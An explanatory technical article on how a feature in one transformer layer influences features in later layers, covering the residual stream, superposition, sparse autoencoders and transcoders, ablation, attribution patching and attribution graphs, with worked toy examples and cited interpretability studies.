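# How a feature in one transformer layer influences a feature in a later layer

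## Transformer layers and the features inside them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises a list of numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks arrive at their outputs, have found that many recognisable properties of a text, such as a word being the name of a city, correspond to particular patterns in those numbers. They call these patterns features. A feature in an early layer can change which features appear in later layers, and chains of such changes are one way to describe how a model computes its output from its input.

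The structure of a transformer layer means that an early feature can influence a later one in four ways. The early feature may stay in place until a later layer uses it. Attention may carry it to another token, or the feature may change where attention goes. The nonlinear part of a layer may combine it with other features. Finally, the feature may affect the rescaling step before each part of the layer, which makes everything else weaker or stronger.

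### One layer, written out

The model first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Let $x$ be the vector at one token position as it enters a layer. The layer updates it twice:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(N(x))$$

$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(N(x'))$$

$N$ is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next block uses it. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head's QK circuit assigns weights, summing to one, to the current position and all earlier ones. Its OV circuit transforms the vectors at those positions, and the head adds up the results using those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of numbers called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to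 each, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. So the Attention term above depends on earlier positions as well as on $x$, and the MLP term does not.

Early transformers normalised the output of each block, but Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern ones consistently normalise the input. Some do both, such as Google's Gemma 3 models, which also normalise each block's output before adding it back. Other current designs change the inside of the attention block or the MLP, such as by splitting the MLP into many "experts" and running only a few on each token. All of these designs keep the two additions shown by the plus signs, which matter most for what follows.

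Because each block only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is a plain sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)} \right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the starting vector for the token, and $\mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}$ and $\mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}$ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer $\ell$. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream and proposed treating it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. Each block reads from it by first multiplying its current value by a matrix (normalisation aside), and writes to it by adding its output. What a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block adds the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that these points were new, and they worked them out on toy models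 with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure holds at any size.

An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The later layers have just as many, all reading from the same vector. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading part of it and writing back the negative.

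### Features as directions

The individual coordinates of the residual stream don't generally have meanings of their own, because one could rotate the stream, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The neurons inside an MLP are better candidates for units of meaning, since the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But in language models a single neuron commonly responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.

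The usual alternative is to treat a feature as a direction, a fixed vector in the $d$-dimensional space, with an activation that measures how much of the feature is present. The classic example comes from older word-embedding models, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction one could add and subtract. The architecture also gives a reason to expect directions, because every block starts with a matrix multiplication, and each row of the matrix computes the dot product of the input with a direction. Any later block can therefore extract a property stored along a direction in one step, while a property stored in a nonlinear form takes extra layers to extract.

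*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong claim, that all concepts are directions in a model's activations, from a weak claim, that some are. The weak claim has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in the activations, and adding a direction to the activations can change behaviour in the expected way. The evidence against the strong claim is that some representations spread over several interacting dimensions and some computations rely on nonlinear structure. Even a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of the model's representations of it. Researchers have found a direction that switches a model's refusals on and off, but Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may have other representations elsewhere in the same model.

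Models appear to hold far more than $d$ features, although only $d$ directions can all be at right angles to each other in a $d$-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can happen in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, placed them at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network stored more than two in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

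When feature directions overlap, an active feature produces false readings along the directions of other features. Suppose five directions are spaced evenly round a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a dot product gives about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the two farther ones. Subtracting 0.31 and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these false readings. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, its false reading doubles to 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction. The scheme works only when features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity determines whether the network uses it.

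Features interfere with each other much less in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, and there is room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps still add up. With a hundred other features active at strength 1, their stray contributions to any one reading come to about 0.16. Trained directions need not be random, so these estimates may not hold for them. The overlaps also create connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) see these connections as a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than on one example at a time.

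Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with it, but Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

### Two ways of finding features

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. The standard way to get one is to train a second, much simpler network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes an activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry $i$ has a read direction $v_i$, a write direction $u_i$, an offset $b_i$ and (in the common "JumpReLU" design) a threshold $\theta_i$. The SAE computes

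$$h_i = v_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = h_i \text{ if } h_i > \theta_i \text{, otherwise } 0, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i a_i u_i + c$$

where $h_i$ is the pre-activation, $a_i$ the activation and $c$ a constant vector. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as it can while penalising the number of non-zero activations. In Gemma Scope 2, a public set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the SAEs have between about 16,000 and a million entries, and the training targets run from 10 to 150 active entries per token. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is most active and give it a name.

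The two directions of one entry are related but different vectors. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) starts training with each read direction parallel to its write direction, then lets them diverge. This makes sense because, when directions overlap, the best vector for detecting a feature among its neighbours may not be the vector that represents it.

A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output, $\mathrm{MLP}(N(x'))$, from the MLP's input, $N(x')$. It therefore approximates the computation the MLP performs, rather than describing the activations at one point in the model as an SAE does.

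For tracing influence this changes a good deal. Suppose an SAE on the residual stream at layer 5 has an active "Paris" entry. The MLP at layer 5 may have just put it there, or it may have been sitting in the stream since layer 1, and the SAE gives no way to tell. If a transcoder entry is active at layer 5, then its write direction is part of what that MLP adds at that point, at least according to the imitation. The second difference concerns what lies between features. An SAE entry before an MLP and another after it have all of that MLP's neurons between them. Transcoders stand in for the MLPs themselves, so the only nonlinearity left in them is each entry's own threshold. As McDougall and colleagues put it, direct connections between transcoder entries then become linear, provided one holds the attention patterns fixed. (The normalisation scales have to stay fixed as well.)

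Many MLPs compute a function that is partly close to linear. Some transcoders, including those in Gemma Scope 2, can have an extra matrix that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix can capture the linear part, so the dictionary only has to represent the rest.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses cross-layer transcoders to shorten the chains. In these dictionaries, each entry reads from the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate write direction for each. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version combined them all into features at layer 1. That graph is far easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does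 rebuild its Copenhagen feature layer after layer, the shorter graph hides it. Cross-layer dictionaries also need a lot of compute and memory, since the number of write matrices grows with the square of the number of layers.

### What the dictionaries leave out

No dictionary reconstructs its target exactly. The difference between the target and the reconstruction is the reconstruction error, which contains whatever the model represents or computes that the dictionary has no feature for. Ameisen and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. Their 30-million-feature transcoder for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active.

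Errors of that size compound when one layer's output feeds the next. When every MLP in the 18-layer model was replaced with its reconstruction, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the test kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still cite this figure in 2026 but warn against generalizing from it, because the model was small, the sequences were short, and nobody has adequately tested such dictionaries on text unlike their training data.

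An analyst can fill the gap by adding the missing part back as an "error" term at each layer. The numbers then match the original model exactly on the prompt being studied, but the error terms are unexplained and have no inputs, and sometimes they account for most of the activity. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request, written in scrambled capitals, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly everything active on the scrambled words was error, so they could not trace the source of the refusal.

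Even a transcoder with low error might produce the right outputs by a different internal method from the MLP's, and only interventions on the original model can rule that out. The dictionary entries depend partly on chance in training. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features, with the frequent and semantically clear ones the most stable. A broad entry can also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, an entry for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a narrower "short" entry already includes part of its direction. When an experiment shows that one feature influences another, the result applies to two entries in a particular dictionary, and a different dictionary might have divided the model's activations into different features.

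### The question in symbols

Take one feature at layer 5, the source, and one at layer 12, the target, both from transcoders. Write $a$ for the source's activation and $u$ for its write direction, so that the MLP at layer 5 adds $a\,u$ to the residual stream at that token. Write $v$ for the target's read direction. Six more attention blocks and six more MLPs then add their own outputs to the stream, and so does the attention block of layer 12, before the target's pre-activation

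$$h = v \cdot N(x') + b$$

either clears its threshold or falls short. The vector $a\,u$ is still one term in the sum $x'$. It has also been part of the input to all thirteen of those blocks, at its own position and, through attention, possibly at later ones. What, then, can the feature at layer 5 do to the one at layer 12?

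## What it means for one feature to influence another

Suppose a feature at layer 5 stands for "Paris" and one at layer 12 stands for "France", and both are usually active on the same tokens. The first may be influencing the second, or both may be responding separately to the word "Eiffel". A researcher can look for four kinds of evidence of a link: the features are active together, their directions are similar, removing the earlier feature changes the later one, and the later feature has a large derivative with respect to the earlier one. Only the last two concern cause and effect, and they can give different results.

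### Features that go together

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compared every feature in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, with every feature in the next layer. The SAEs have 24,576 entries per layer, which makes about six billion pairs. For each pair, the study used activations over 10 million tokens to compute the ordinary correlation and three measures of overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier one is active when the later one is.

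Some results look like logic gates. Two layer-1 features, one for Baltic countries and one for place names around Estonia, were each active on at least 99.9% of the tokens where a layer-2 "Estonia" feature was active. The model may compute the layer-2 feature from those two, but the counts would look the same if it computed all three from the token "Estonia". Most pairs of features are also rarely active together. Between layers 4 and 5, about 86% of pairs were active together on ten or fewer of the 10 million tokens.

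More recent work matches features more precisely but still provides the same kind of evidence. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) follows features through GPT-2 Large by linking each one to its counterparts in the next layer. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" keeps a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, while a feature for speech splits into one for content and one for attribution. These links show which features correspond, which is useful for labelling them, but don't by themselves show that an earlier feature causes a later one to activate.

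How often a feature is active also poorly predicts its causal role. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between the two across 20 SAEs. The positive correlation came entirely from one design, the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every token. In the other three designs, rarely active features were more likely to be causal.

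Similarity of direction is the easiest evidence to gather, since it requires no text. Balcells and colleagues tried comparing write directions in adjacent layers but gave up after unpromising early results. They suggest that the model may represent the same property along slowly shifting directions, and that comparing fixed vectors ignores the data passing through the model. The dot product $u \cdot v$ of the source's write direction and the target's read direction is more relevant to influence than the angle between two write directions. Even a large $u \cdot v$ only means that the target would respond if the source were active and its vector reached the target unchanged.

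### Removing the source

Ablation shows what the target's activation would have been on the same text without the source. Balcells and colleagues ran the model once and stored the SAE's reconstruction error at the earlier layer. Then they ran it again with the source's activation set to zero, rebuilt the residual stream from the remaining features, added the stored error back, and recorded how the next layer's features changed. Without the stored error, the SAE's inaccuracy would look like an effect of the ablation.

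They did this for samples of feature pairs at every level of similarity. The average ablation effect rose with all four measures, though least clearly with Jaccard similarity, and they conclude that the measures are "at least weak indicators of the true causal effect". So correlation can help a researcher choose which pairs to ablate, but the researcher still needs the ablation to measure the causal effect.

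Ablation can also miss real influence when two sources would each be enough to activate the target, because removing either one changes nothing. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active on only one vocabulary item, so it is clear what each feature should do. Deleting one lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. In one family of dictionaries, however, the token's rank stayed within a factor of two of the original 96–98% of the time, which Cho and colleagues attribute to local redundancy. Two other families showed more robust effects. When an ablation has little effect, the cause may therefore be the dictionary rather than the model.

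The researcher also has to choose what value to substitute for the source. Zero is the obvious choice, but an average value or the value from a contrasting prompt may be closer to what the model normally encounters. This choice can greatly affect the result. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) splits the flow of information within each layer of BERT, an older language model, into an attention part and an MLP part. The reference value chosen for attention was the main factor in how well the two parts together matched a measurement of the whole layer.

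### Attribution patching

Ablating every source separately takes one run of the model per source, and a single prompt can have thousands of active features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from derivatives. Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, which may be a number computed from the model's output or the pre-activation of a target feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of changing a source's activation from $a$ to $a'$ as

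$$\mathrm{Effect} = m(\text{prompt} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')) - m(\text{prompt}),$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value by force and lets everything downstream adjust. The estimate is

$$\mathrm{Effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of $m$ with respect to every source's activation. When $a'$ is zero, the estimated change in $m$ is minus the source's activation times this derivative. For the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", $m$ could be the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is", and $a'$ could be the source's activation on "The teachers".

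The derivative is the slope at the feature's current activation, whereas ablation measures the full effect of removing the feature. Multiplying the slope by the change in activation estimates that effect, and the estimate is exact if the output changes linearly over that range. Marks and colleagues found that these estimates were mostly accurate for SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, but too low in the earliest layers. They corrected this by averaging the slope at ten points between the original and ablated activations, a method called integrated gradients. But Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimates for individual connections with measured effects and got an $R^2$ of only 0.27, with the estimates about twice as large as the effects.

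In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace the error to its source. With $\delta$ for the change in a component's activation, which may be a vector, they expand the effect one step further:

$$\mathrm{Effect} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope changes. Since $m$ is at the end of the computation, $H$ includes the curvature of every layer that the change passes through. The curvature of the neuron being changed is easy to compute, but it was almost uncorrelated with this full curvature ($r = 0.04$), and using it alone to correct the estimates made them far worse.

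Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. When Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence with the right name, computing the second-order term in five small steps cut the error from 20% to under 4%. On factual recall in the same model, the same method cut the error only from 53% to 49%. These tests were on attention heads and MLP components rather than features. For SAE features, Zhang and Wang note that the encoder adds its own curvature, and they leave measuring it to future work.

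Attribution patching's errors may be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. It may therefore be enough to use attribution patching for most sources and run the real intervention on a few suspicious ones.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose "Paris" at layer 5 activates "capital city" at layer 8, which activates "France" at layer 12. Part of the influence of "Paris" on "France" then runs through another feature. The direct effect is what remains when no other feature in between may change, and the total effect includes every path. Simply ablating the source and letting the model run measures the total effect. (Marks and colleagues call their measure the "indirect effect", a term from causal mediation analysis, but it includes all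 paths from the source to the output.)

The direct effect can be larger than the total effect when later layers counteract what the source does, because the direct path and the other paths then partly cancel. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined components whose importance attribution patching had badly underestimated. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect. When large positive and negative slopes nearly cancel, a small error in either one can be larger than their sum. They addressed this by blocking the derivative at one downstream layer at a time, so that the slopes no longer cancel.

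A feature's effect also depends on its depth. Cho and colleagues report that deleting an early feature disrupts the layers that follow, while deleting a late one changes the output directly, as expected when few layers remain for it to affect.

Drawing a circuit diagram requires measuring the effects of connections as well as features. Marks and colleagues score each edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ by multiplying the change in $s$, the derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$, and the derivative of the output with respect to $t$. An edge therefore scores highly only if the change it causes in the target also affects the output.

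Edges between two residual-stream features in adjacent layers need a correction. The derivative from one to the other includes influence that has passed through the attention and MLP features in between, and those features already have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract these contributions:

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial s} - \sum_{k} \frac{\partial t}{\partial k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial s},$$

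where $k$ runs over the nodes between, including the reconstruction errors. In Pythia, where the attention and MLP blocks of a layer work side by side on the same input, this leaves just the influence that stayed in the stream.

One test of the method used subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because the feature circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance.

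"Sparse Feature Circuits" also describes an experiment with a classifier of professions, trained on data where gender perfectly predicted the profession. A person looked through the circuit and ablated the features that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88.5%, which is decent evidence that those features did what their labels suggested.

### Deriving the routes from the layer equations

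The layer equations show how many kinds of influence there can be. Let the source's activation at position $p$ rise by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that the vector there changes by $\varepsilon u$. Write $\alpha^h_{qr}$ for the attention weight that head $h$ at position $q$ gives to position $r$, and $M_h$ for the matrix of that head's OV circuit. To first order, the vector that leaves the layer at position $q$ changes by

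$$\Delta x''_q = \Delta x_q + \sum_{h,r} M_h \left[ \alpha^h_{qr}\, \Delta N(x_r) + \Delta \alpha^h_{qr}\, N(x_r) \right] + \Delta\, \mathrm{MLP}(N(x'_q)).$$

The term $\Delta x_q$ is the residual route, which equals $\varepsilon u$ at the source's position and zero elsewhere. The sum is the attention route, and it has two parts because a head's output is a product of weights and contents. In the first part, the head applies the same weights to the changed content. In the second, the source changes the weights, so the head takes more from some positions and less from others. The last term is the MLP route.

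Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the same division when they connect SAE features in adjacent layers. Each edge is the sum of a residual, an attention and an MLP term. With the attention weights at their observed values, the attention term is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, (u_t \cdot M_h u_s)\, \alpha^h_{ts},$$

where $s$ and $t$ mark the source and the target. They chose SAEs at every layer so that no edge could pass through more than one attention layer. Between two transcoder features many layers apart, the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. The disadvantage is that the MLPs are back between the features, so attributions through them are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

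Normalisation has no term of its own in the equation, because it acts on what the blocks read. For RMSNorm, leaving aside a learned gain on each coordinate, $N(x) = x/s$, where $s$ is now the root mean square of the vector's entries. A small change in $x$ gives

$$\Delta N(x) = \frac{\Delta x}{s} - \frac{x\, \Delta s}{s^2}.$$

Normalisation divides the source's contribution by $s$. If the source also makes the vector longer, $s$ increases, which slightly scales down everything else in $x$. Normalisation is therefore a factor within the attention and MLP terms, and within the calculation of the target from the stream, rather than a fourth term added to the other three. It should still count as a route, since a source can affect a target through $\Delta s$ alone.

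### Whether the list is complete

This list of routes is complete for a single pass through a standard transformer, because the layer equations contain no other operations. The routes can combine because the MLP's input, $x'$, already contains the attention output. A head can move a source to a new position, and the MLP of the same layer can then act on it there. In a mixture-of-experts model, the source may also change which experts run, which adds a nonlinearity inside the MLP term. An extra normalisation on a block's output, as in Gemma 3, adds another factor.

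The one route of influence outside the layers is the text the model generates. Each generated token becomes part of the model's next input, so a feature that changes which token is chosen also changes every later feature that depends on that token.

The threshold in an SAE's encoder can also make a source appear to influence a target. If the source pushes the target's pre-activation from just below the threshold to just above it, the reported activation jumps from zero to the threshold value, although the residual stream has barely changed. In a TopK SAE, a target can drop to zero because another feature overtook it in the ranking. The model itself computes neither the threshold nor the ranking. Kamath and colleagues therefore treat the SAE's encoder as "just a tool to infer feature activations" and leave it out of their edges, which is why the formula above uses the target's write direction.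 A transcoder's threshold is different because it stands in for the MLP's real nonlinearity.

### Freezing

Derivatives mix all these effects together, and each edge then depends on everything else that is active. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by using transcoders and freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt, which makes the direct connections linear. The edge from a source to a target is

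$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the ways in which attention heads and the residual stream can take the source's write direction to the target's read direction. The target's pre-activation is, apart from constants, the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

The sources in this sum include the features of earlier layers, the token embeddings and the reconstruction errors. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning it to the nodes with the most influence on the output typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

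The sections on the routes will use a small example in which the residual stream has four dimensions and holds the vector $x = (2, 2, 1, 0)$. The source has write direction $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and activation 2, so it supplies all of the first coordinate. The target at the same position has read direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$ and no offset. Before normalisation, the virtual weight is $u \cdot v = 0.6$ and the source contributes $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The root mean square of $x$ is $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$. With that denominator frozen, $w = 0.6/1.5 = 0.4$ and the edge is $A = 2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$. The rest of $x$ is orthogonal to $v$, so 0.8 is also the target's entire pre-activation.

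Ablating the source lowers the pre-activation from 0.8 to 0, as the frozen edge predicts. For a doubled source, the frozen edge predicts a pre-activation of 1.6. In the unfrozen calculation, doubling the source also lengthens the vector, which raises the denominator to about 2.29, so the pre-activation reaches only 1.05. The unfrozen derivative at the starting point is about 0.22, and multiplying it by the activation gives an attribution of 0.44, roughly half the effect of the ablation. So ablation, attribution and the frozen edge can give different answers even with one source, one target and no MLP.

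The graph leaves out any influence that passes through the frozen quantities. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but almost none from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly works by changing where attention goes, which the graph cannot include because attention patterns are frozen. The graph also omits features that are inactive because something suppressed them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are suppressed when the model recognises a name. Finding out why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where those features are active.

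If a researcher tests a direct edge by changing the source feature with attention still frozen, the test is nearly certain to succeed, because it multiplies the same vectors that were used to compute the edge. Researchers learn more by checking whether the predicted indirect effects appear further downstream.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the MLP instead of replacing it. It fixes the attention scores, the RMSNorm scale and the activation of every MLP neuron, then divides each neuron's output among the components of its input. The parts add up to the original vector with no reconstruction error. But the shares come from a softmax, which gives every component a positive share, even those that have no effect on the neuron or push its activation down. Other rules would give an equally exact total, so the exact total doesn't show that this division is right. The method can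 still be useful. When a prompt contained false information, masking the tokens it identified as responsible raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on one factual benchmark from 10% to 43%.

### Four tests

The routes should have different effects, and four tests can help tell them apart. One can test linearity by setting the source to half and to twice its normal activation and checking whether the effect on the target changes in proportion, then changing two sources separately and together to see whether their effects add up. Ablation alone isn't enough, because in the toy example the frozen edge predicted the effect of ablation perfectly but the effect of doubling badly.

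Testing whether a feature's influence depends on context requires making the same change to the source feature in many texts. If the effect on the target varies in size or sign, it depends on what else is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether a feature's effects on the model's output depend on context, and borrows the distinction between values and pointers from programming. A value-like feature should have much the same effect in every text. A pointer-like feature has a consistent role, but the words it promotes change with the text. For example, it might promote whichever name came earlier. A researcher who averaged the effects over many texts could easily conclude that such a feature does very little.

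Locality can be tested by changing the source feature at one token position and recording the target feature at that position and all later ones. Only attention moves information between positions within a forward pass, so any effect at another position must have passed through at least one attention head, although an MLP may have transformed it before or after.

Selectivity describes how many later features respond to a change in the source feature. We can measure it by changing the source, recording every feature in a later layer, and comparing the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length. We need this comparison because feature directions overlap, so almost any change to the residual stream slightly shifts many pre-activations.

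## Influence through the residual stream

A feature can influence a later one without any block acting on it. Its vector stays in the residual stream, and the later feature reads it from there. If the source writes $a\,u$ at layer 5, the stream that the target reads at layer 12 is

$$x' = a\,u + r,$$

where $r$ is the starting vector plus everything else that the blocks have written. Leaving normalisation aside, a target with read direction $v$ has the pre-activation

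$$h = a\,(v \cdot u) + v \cdot r + b.$$

The first term is the source's contribution, which is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ in the four-dimensional example from the previous section. If another feature writes $(0, 0, 0, -1)$ to the stream, the target's pre-activation drops from 1.2 to 0.4, but the source still contributes 1.2.

### What the sum predicts

The contribution depends only on the source's activation and the virtual weight $v \cdot u$, which is fixed after training. This determines how the residual route should do on the four tests. Doubling the source's activation doubles its contribution to 2.4, and the contributions of several sources add up. The weight is the same in every text. The contribution stays at the source's own token. It reaches each target in proportion to the alignment between $u$ and $v$, so a target whose read direction is orthogonal to $u$ receives nothing, and one whose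 read direction points the opposite way receives a negative contribution.

All of this holds for pre-activations, but the target's activation also depends on its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5. The source alone contributes 1.2, so the target stays off. A second feature that writes $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ adds 0.8, and the target switches on at 2.0. Ablating either source switches it off, so each ablation has an effect of 2.0, and the two effects add up to 4.0, twice the target's activation. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes the related point that two features can activate a target together even when each one's write direction has a low cosine similarity with the target's. A researcher who looks only for high similarities will miss both.

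The sum is arithmetic, so no experiment on an ordinary transformer could refute it. But experiments can test whether later blocks leave the source's vector unchanged and whether that vector affects later features.

### Four meanings of "propagation"

Researchers often say that a feature propagates through the layers, but they can mean different things. Suppose a "Paris" feature writes a vector to the residual stream at layer 5. The dictionary for layer 6 may have its own "Paris" entry, which activates because the vector is still there, so the same feature persists. A feature with a different meaning, such as "France" at layer 12, may read the vector. An MLP in between may detect "Paris" and write the vector again, which strengthens it. A later block may also erase the vector by writing its negative.

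Rewriting and erasing change the residual stream, but a block has to cause them, so strictly they belong to the attention or MLP route. In the example, the source writes 2 to the first coordinate. If an MLP reads this and adds another 1, the target's pre-activation rises from 1.2 to 1.8. If an attention head reads it and writes −1.8, the head contributes −1.08 and the pre-activation falls to 0.12. The residual route supplies 1.2 in both cases. In the attention case, ablating the source and letting the head respond would show a total effect of 0.12, a tenth of the direct effect.

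Later layers can also weaken an earlier vector's influence without erasing it. When they add larger vectors to the residual stream, normalisation shrinks the earlier vector's share of later inputs.

### Erasure in a small model

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components clear space in the stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads that do this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked the output $w$ of each component with a projection ratio,

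$$\mathrm{PR}(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the stream $x$ contains all of $w$ and 0 when it contains none. On 300 samples of text, the output of one head in layer 0 stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention block of layer 2 it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the earlier head's output.

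To test whether those six heads were writing in that direction in response to the layer-0 head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the values that the six heads copy, and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure happened because the heads read the layer-0 head's output and wrote back its negative.

Direct logit attribution can give badly misleading results when later heads erase a component's output. The method multiplies that output by the model's final matrix to see which next tokens it promotes, as if no later block would change it. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method showed the layer-0 head favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head got the same score when its input came from unrelated text, so it can't have been responding to the prompt. Four other heads that scored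 highly on such prompts lost their scores under the same swap, as expected of heads that do respond to the prompt. Over a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the layer-0 head appeared to contribute.

This result comes from one head in one very small model, and the study looked at whole head outputs rather than features. But a virtual weight rests on the same assumption as direct logit attribution. With more layers between two features, there are more chances for a block to remove the source's vector before the target reads it.

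### Does the same feature persist?

Testing whether a feature persists requires a rule for deciding when features in two layers are the same. Using their correlations from GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if some feature in the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. A feature with no such successor "disappears", and one with no such predecessor "appears". One feature for the word "panic" kept a successor through six layers in a row, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers.

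A feature might seem to vanish only because the next layer's SAE fails to represent it. The feature would then still be in the stream, as part of that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues projected the error onto the directions of the vanished features and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged with others.

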